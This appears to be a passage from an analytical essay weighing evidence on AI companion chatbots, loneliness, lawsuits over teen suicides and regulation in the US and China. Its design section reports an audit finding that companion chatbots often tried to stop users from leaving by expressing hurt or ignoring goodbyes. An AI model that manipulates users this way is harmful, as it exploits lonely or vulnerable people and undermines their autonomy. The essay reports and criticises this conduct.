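OpenAI made a root-cause argument in court in November 2025, when it answered the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. Claims Journal reports that the company called his death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing, Raine told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including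 Raine, for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are important evidence, but they don't rule out that the chatbot contributed to his death. He might have died without it, or it might have harmed him when he was already vulnerable. In the second case, OpenAI could still be liable under the substantial-factor test that the K.G.M. jury applied to Meta and YouTube. The 100 referrals are a better defense because they concern what the product did. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued, so a court would need to examine everything else the chatbot told him.

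OpenAI can reasonably argue in court that the user was already at risk, because the family has to prove causation. The same point would be deflection if someone used it against a rule on how chatbots handle suicidal users, because such a rule is meant to protect people already at risk.

Not every plaintiff fits OpenAI's description. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases against technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI, which it expects to join a coordinated proceeding over ChatGPT in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These are one side's allegations, and a teenager without a diagnosis may still be in distress that nobody has noticed.

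Independent commentators have also objected that restrictions would hurt lonely people. In TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*, after China's rules took effect in July 2026, the British therapist Amy Sutton called companions "another symptom" of a shift towards individualism. She pointed to the closure of pubs, community centers and youth clubs, and warned that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere". She still wants more regulation, and criticizes companions designed to keep users coming back. Her argument is more useful than the essay's because she makes two testable claims, that companions relieve loneliness and that people would switch to something else if they were banned, and doesn't conclude from them that governments should do nothing.

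The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, compares the new bills to earlier scares. Its report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns against "moral panic". Past scares are a weak guide, since critics were wrong about comic books but right about cigarettes. But Ambrose writes that recent suicides and violence "establish a clear need" for effective rules. The report supports parental controls, a setting that marks a device as a child's, and measures for conversations about suicide. It opposes age checks for everyone, time limits and bans for minors. Its disagreement with supporters of regulation is therefore about which rules to pass.

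### Is loneliness rising?

Estimates of how many people are lonely vary widely. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a World Health Organization figure of one person in six, while *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites American estimates of chronic loneliness ranging from 30 to 60 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers define and measure loneliness. A single figure also can't show whether loneliness is rising or falling.

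The evidence that loneliness has risen is strongest for young people. Susanne Buecker and colleagues (2021) combined 345 studies of people aged 18 to 29 and found that average loneliness rose by about half a standard deviation between 1976 and 2019. The PISA results also suggest that loneliness at school has risen. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year, which shows that loneliness is common among older people but not that it is growing.

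The essay is therefore right that many young people are lonely and that AI companions didn't start the problem, since Character.AI opened to the public only in 2022. But companions could be adding to it now.

### Why surveys and lawsuits are weak evidence

Lonely people are more likely to look for an AI companion, which makes surveys of users hard to interpret. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion, and so do 100 of the other 800. Then 50 percent of the 200 users are lonely, compared with 12.5 percent of the 800 non-users. Users are four times as likely to be lonely, even though the companion has had no effect on anyone. If 20 of the lonely users then stop being lonely because of the companion, 40 percent of users are still lonely, and a survey would make the companion look harmful even though it helped.

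Selection can also make companions look more helpful than they are, because people who get nothing from one tend to stop using it, and a survey of current users misses them. De Freitas and colleagues describe a study of students who used the companion app Replika. The students were lonelier than average but felt well supported by the app. Bernstein (2026) reports in *From Bans to Recalls* that 3 percent of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That would be a large benefit if it held for users in general, but the study can't show what would have happened to those students without the app.

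*Nature Human Behaviour* published the Stanford-led survey of adult Character.AI users in August 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, reports that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall (a coefficient of 0.27). But at the same intensity of use, people who used them mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used them for other purposes (−0.48). That difference is about as large as the gap between single people and other respondents (−0.47). People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, as we would expect if loneliness came first.

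The survey can't show which came first, but one of its results counts a little against AI companions. If AI companions made up for a lack of friends, having few friends should matter less to people who use them for companionship, but the survey found no sign of this.

Studies that follow people over time are somewhat better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict later well-being. People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the end spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link was small, about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of involvement. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in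 the same final survey, so losing touch with friends could have led people to chatbots instead.

Loneliness and AI companion use may each increase the other. A 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries found signs of both effects, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). A two-year study led by Aalto University in Finland suggests that companions comfort users at first but can later pull them away from other people, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. If this is right, loneliness is a deeper cause and the companion is a contributing cause.

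Lawsuits can show in detail what a chatbot told one person, but not how often chatbots do harm. If Character.AI's 20 million users died by suicide at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 2,800 would die each year even if the chatbot affected none of them, and some of their families would find distressing conversations. But most people harmed by a product never sue, and many families never see the messages. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, and they would need the companies' data to do it well.

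### What the trials found

Randomized trials avoid the selection problem. De Freitas and colleagues compared a single session with an AI companion to talking with another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as the other person and better than the videos. In a longer experiment, it also reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but human company usually offers more than one conversation in an experiment.

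A team from MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, since everyone used a chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

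Supporters of regulation often cite another result, that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for changes during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone lonelier and leads them to talk to the chatbot more. Bernstein, who cites a paper from the same project, therefore goes too far in writing that heavy, long-term use "increases loneliness". Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, while the Stanford Review essay puts the average on companion apps at two hours.

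*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a chatbot-free group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or human relationships, but it was small enough to have missed a modest effect in either direction. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The review also describes a trial in which a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a supportive chatbot did.

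A trial of ordinary AI assistants instead took the product away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

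Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships and personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even when its users don't want friendship from it. But as in the social media trials, people may have felt better because they expected to. Also, 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Mood and general well-being did not clearly improve.

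The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The main gap is that the larger trials did not recruit people who already relied on a companion. Almost all the evidence is also about adults. For the best test, researchers would recruit several thousand regular companion users, have a randomly chosen group pause for some months, and track how lonely all the participants were and how much they saw other people. They would need to monitor participants closely, since some might be at risk without the companion.

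### Design makes a difference

The strongest evidence against companions concerns how companies design them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of one AI model to make it warmer or colder by measured amounts. The warmer versions simulated emotions, claimed to have experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and gave another 1,506 people a single conversation.

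In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and this gap grew over the month. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. It suggests that users would lose little under a rule against excessive warmth, at least among members of the public who had not sought out a companion.

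Some apps also try to keep users from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), co-written by De Freitas, who found that companions relieve loneliness, audited six apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a program posing as a user exchanged a few messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. In more than a third of these conversations, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by expressing hurt, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the goodbye. The chatbot on Flourish, a wellness app, never did this, so a company can offer a companion that doesn't.

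Whether an AI companion counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares it with both a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose an app raises a lonely man's well-being by three points, but would raise it by five if it encouraged him to see his brother. Banning the app would leave him three points worse off, while a rule requiring the better design would add two points. Trials that compare a companion with no companion can't detect the loss from poor design.

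### What the rules restrict

Lawmakers have chosen very different rules. The table is based mainly on Just Security's comparison of the laws. The last row is Character.AI's own policy, which it adopted after families sued.

| Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; have a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
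| New York | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them they are talking to a computer |
| Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | Address suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; for minors, also restrict manipulative tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment |
| China, in force since July 2026 | For all ages, don't induce emotional dependence, and remind users to take a break after two hours; for minors, offer no virtual partners or relatives |
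| Character.AI, since November 2025 | No open-ended chat for users under 18 |

California also considered a stricter law on AI companions for minors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Bennett School (2025). In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI under state consumer protection laws, accusing the company of endangering children. A state can use a case like this to force a company to change its product without proving what caused any one death, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta.

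China provides the best evidence so far of how companies react to rules on AI companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft rule could place significant burdens on companion makers. The final rule doesn't ban companions for adults, but ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created personas with about ten days' notice. The rule covers "sustained emotional interaction", a vague term, and removing the feature was safer than guessing what regulators would accept. A design rule can therefore turn into a ban if it doesn't clearly define what is allowed.

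Many users grieved. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* quotes one as saying she "did nothing but cry" at home. Some had modeled their companions on dead relatives. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that researchers should study such changes because the relationships affect users' well-being. The grief is a harm, and a longer notice period might have reduced it. But it doesn't show that the companions had been good for people, since Kirk's participants grew sadder about parting from a chatbot that had not improved their health.

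The Chinese case also supports Sutton's warning about substitution. ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and smaller apps kept running. OxyContin users moved to heroin because their need persisted and a close substitute was available. The same is true of lonely people and other chatbots, although nobody has shown that those chatbots are more dangerous. Companion apps are also hard to separate from other AI products. In Kirk's sample, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, most of them through general assistants such as ChatGPT. A rule that applies to every chatbot leaves fewer ways around it than a ban on companion apps, although minors can still register with an adult's details, as some do in China.

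People may also replace a chatbot with human company, which would make a restriction more useful. Some participants in Zhao's trial did so, but the researchers had blocked nearly every popular assistant at once, which no law does.

Researchers have not yet established whether any of these rules has reduced loneliness or self-harm. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because the software has become better at detecting distress, so it won't show whether the law works. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots, but by the summer of 2026 the inquiry had produced no rule or enforcement action.

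Character.AI's policy would make a good natural experiment. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 in November 2025 with users who were just over, and see whether the younger group slept better, saw friends more often or moved to other chatbots. They would need the company's cooperation or a large survey. In China, they could compare people who lost an AI companion with people whose app kept running.

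### Whether a deeper remedy would do more

The Stanford Review essay gives some evidence for the deeper remedies it recommends, reporting that a Vancouver program of social events in apartment buildings reduced isolation by 63 percent. But the essay mentions no comparison group, and people who come to such events may be more ready than others to make friends.

Regular phone calls have better support. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week program in which loneliness fell when trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes and listened with empathy. They also cite reviews that found good one-to-one contact with another person more effective than some technological remedies, including robot pets. The best argument for an AI companion is that it is hard to find enough callers, while a companion is cheap and available at any hour. A trial comparing the effects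 and costs of the calls, a well-designed companion and no help would be more useful than another survey of users.

### The judgement so far

For adults, this evidence favors regulating the design of companions over banning them. Companions probably give some lonely people short-term relief, and a ban would take that away without treating the loneliness. Rules that stop companions from manipulating users who say goodbye, or that require them to respond safely to suicidal users, would preserve that relief. The case for a ban would be much stronger if a large trial found that lonely adults who stopped using companions did better over several months than those who continued.

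The balance is different for children. They are less able to judge the risk, their parents may not know about the conversations, and there are almost no trials to show that companions help them. Bernstein compares a ban for minors to a product recall, in which the company has to show that its product is safe before selling it again. That burden of proof is reasonable when the possible harm is a child's death. A ban could also leave an isolated teenager with one less source of support, so a government that passes one should measure its effects.

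The table applies the five claims in a root-cause argument to AI companions. The third column says how far the evidence supports each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence in the claim | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions cause no harm | Warmer designs increased attachment without improving health; heavier use goes with slightly lower well-being, but selection may explain that; lawsuits allege severe harm to individuals | Low. Some users probably come to harm, but the average effect on adults is unclear and may be small | A large trial of regular users, including lonely ones, that found no harm over several months |
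| They cause less harm than loneliness does | Loneliness is widespread and was rising among young adults before companions existed | Fairly high, but this is no reason to reject a rule | Evidence that companions now cause a large share of loneliness |
| People will switch to something else | Chinese users had other apps to move to; most people who seek companionship from AI use general assistants | Moderate for a ban on particular apps, low for design rules that cover every chatbot | Data on where users went after a restriction, and whether they were better or worse off |
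| A deeper remedy would do more good | Phone calls and human peers reduced loneliness in trials; community programs have weaker evidence | Moderate for human contact, low for the essay's wider social program; cities can do both | A trial that compared human contact with a well-designed companion, including costs |
| Someone else is responsible | Parents, schools and health services can all fail a lonely person, but only the company controls the design | Moderate for adults who understand the risk, low for children; partly a moral question | Court findings on what companies knew, and on whether parents could have seen the danger |
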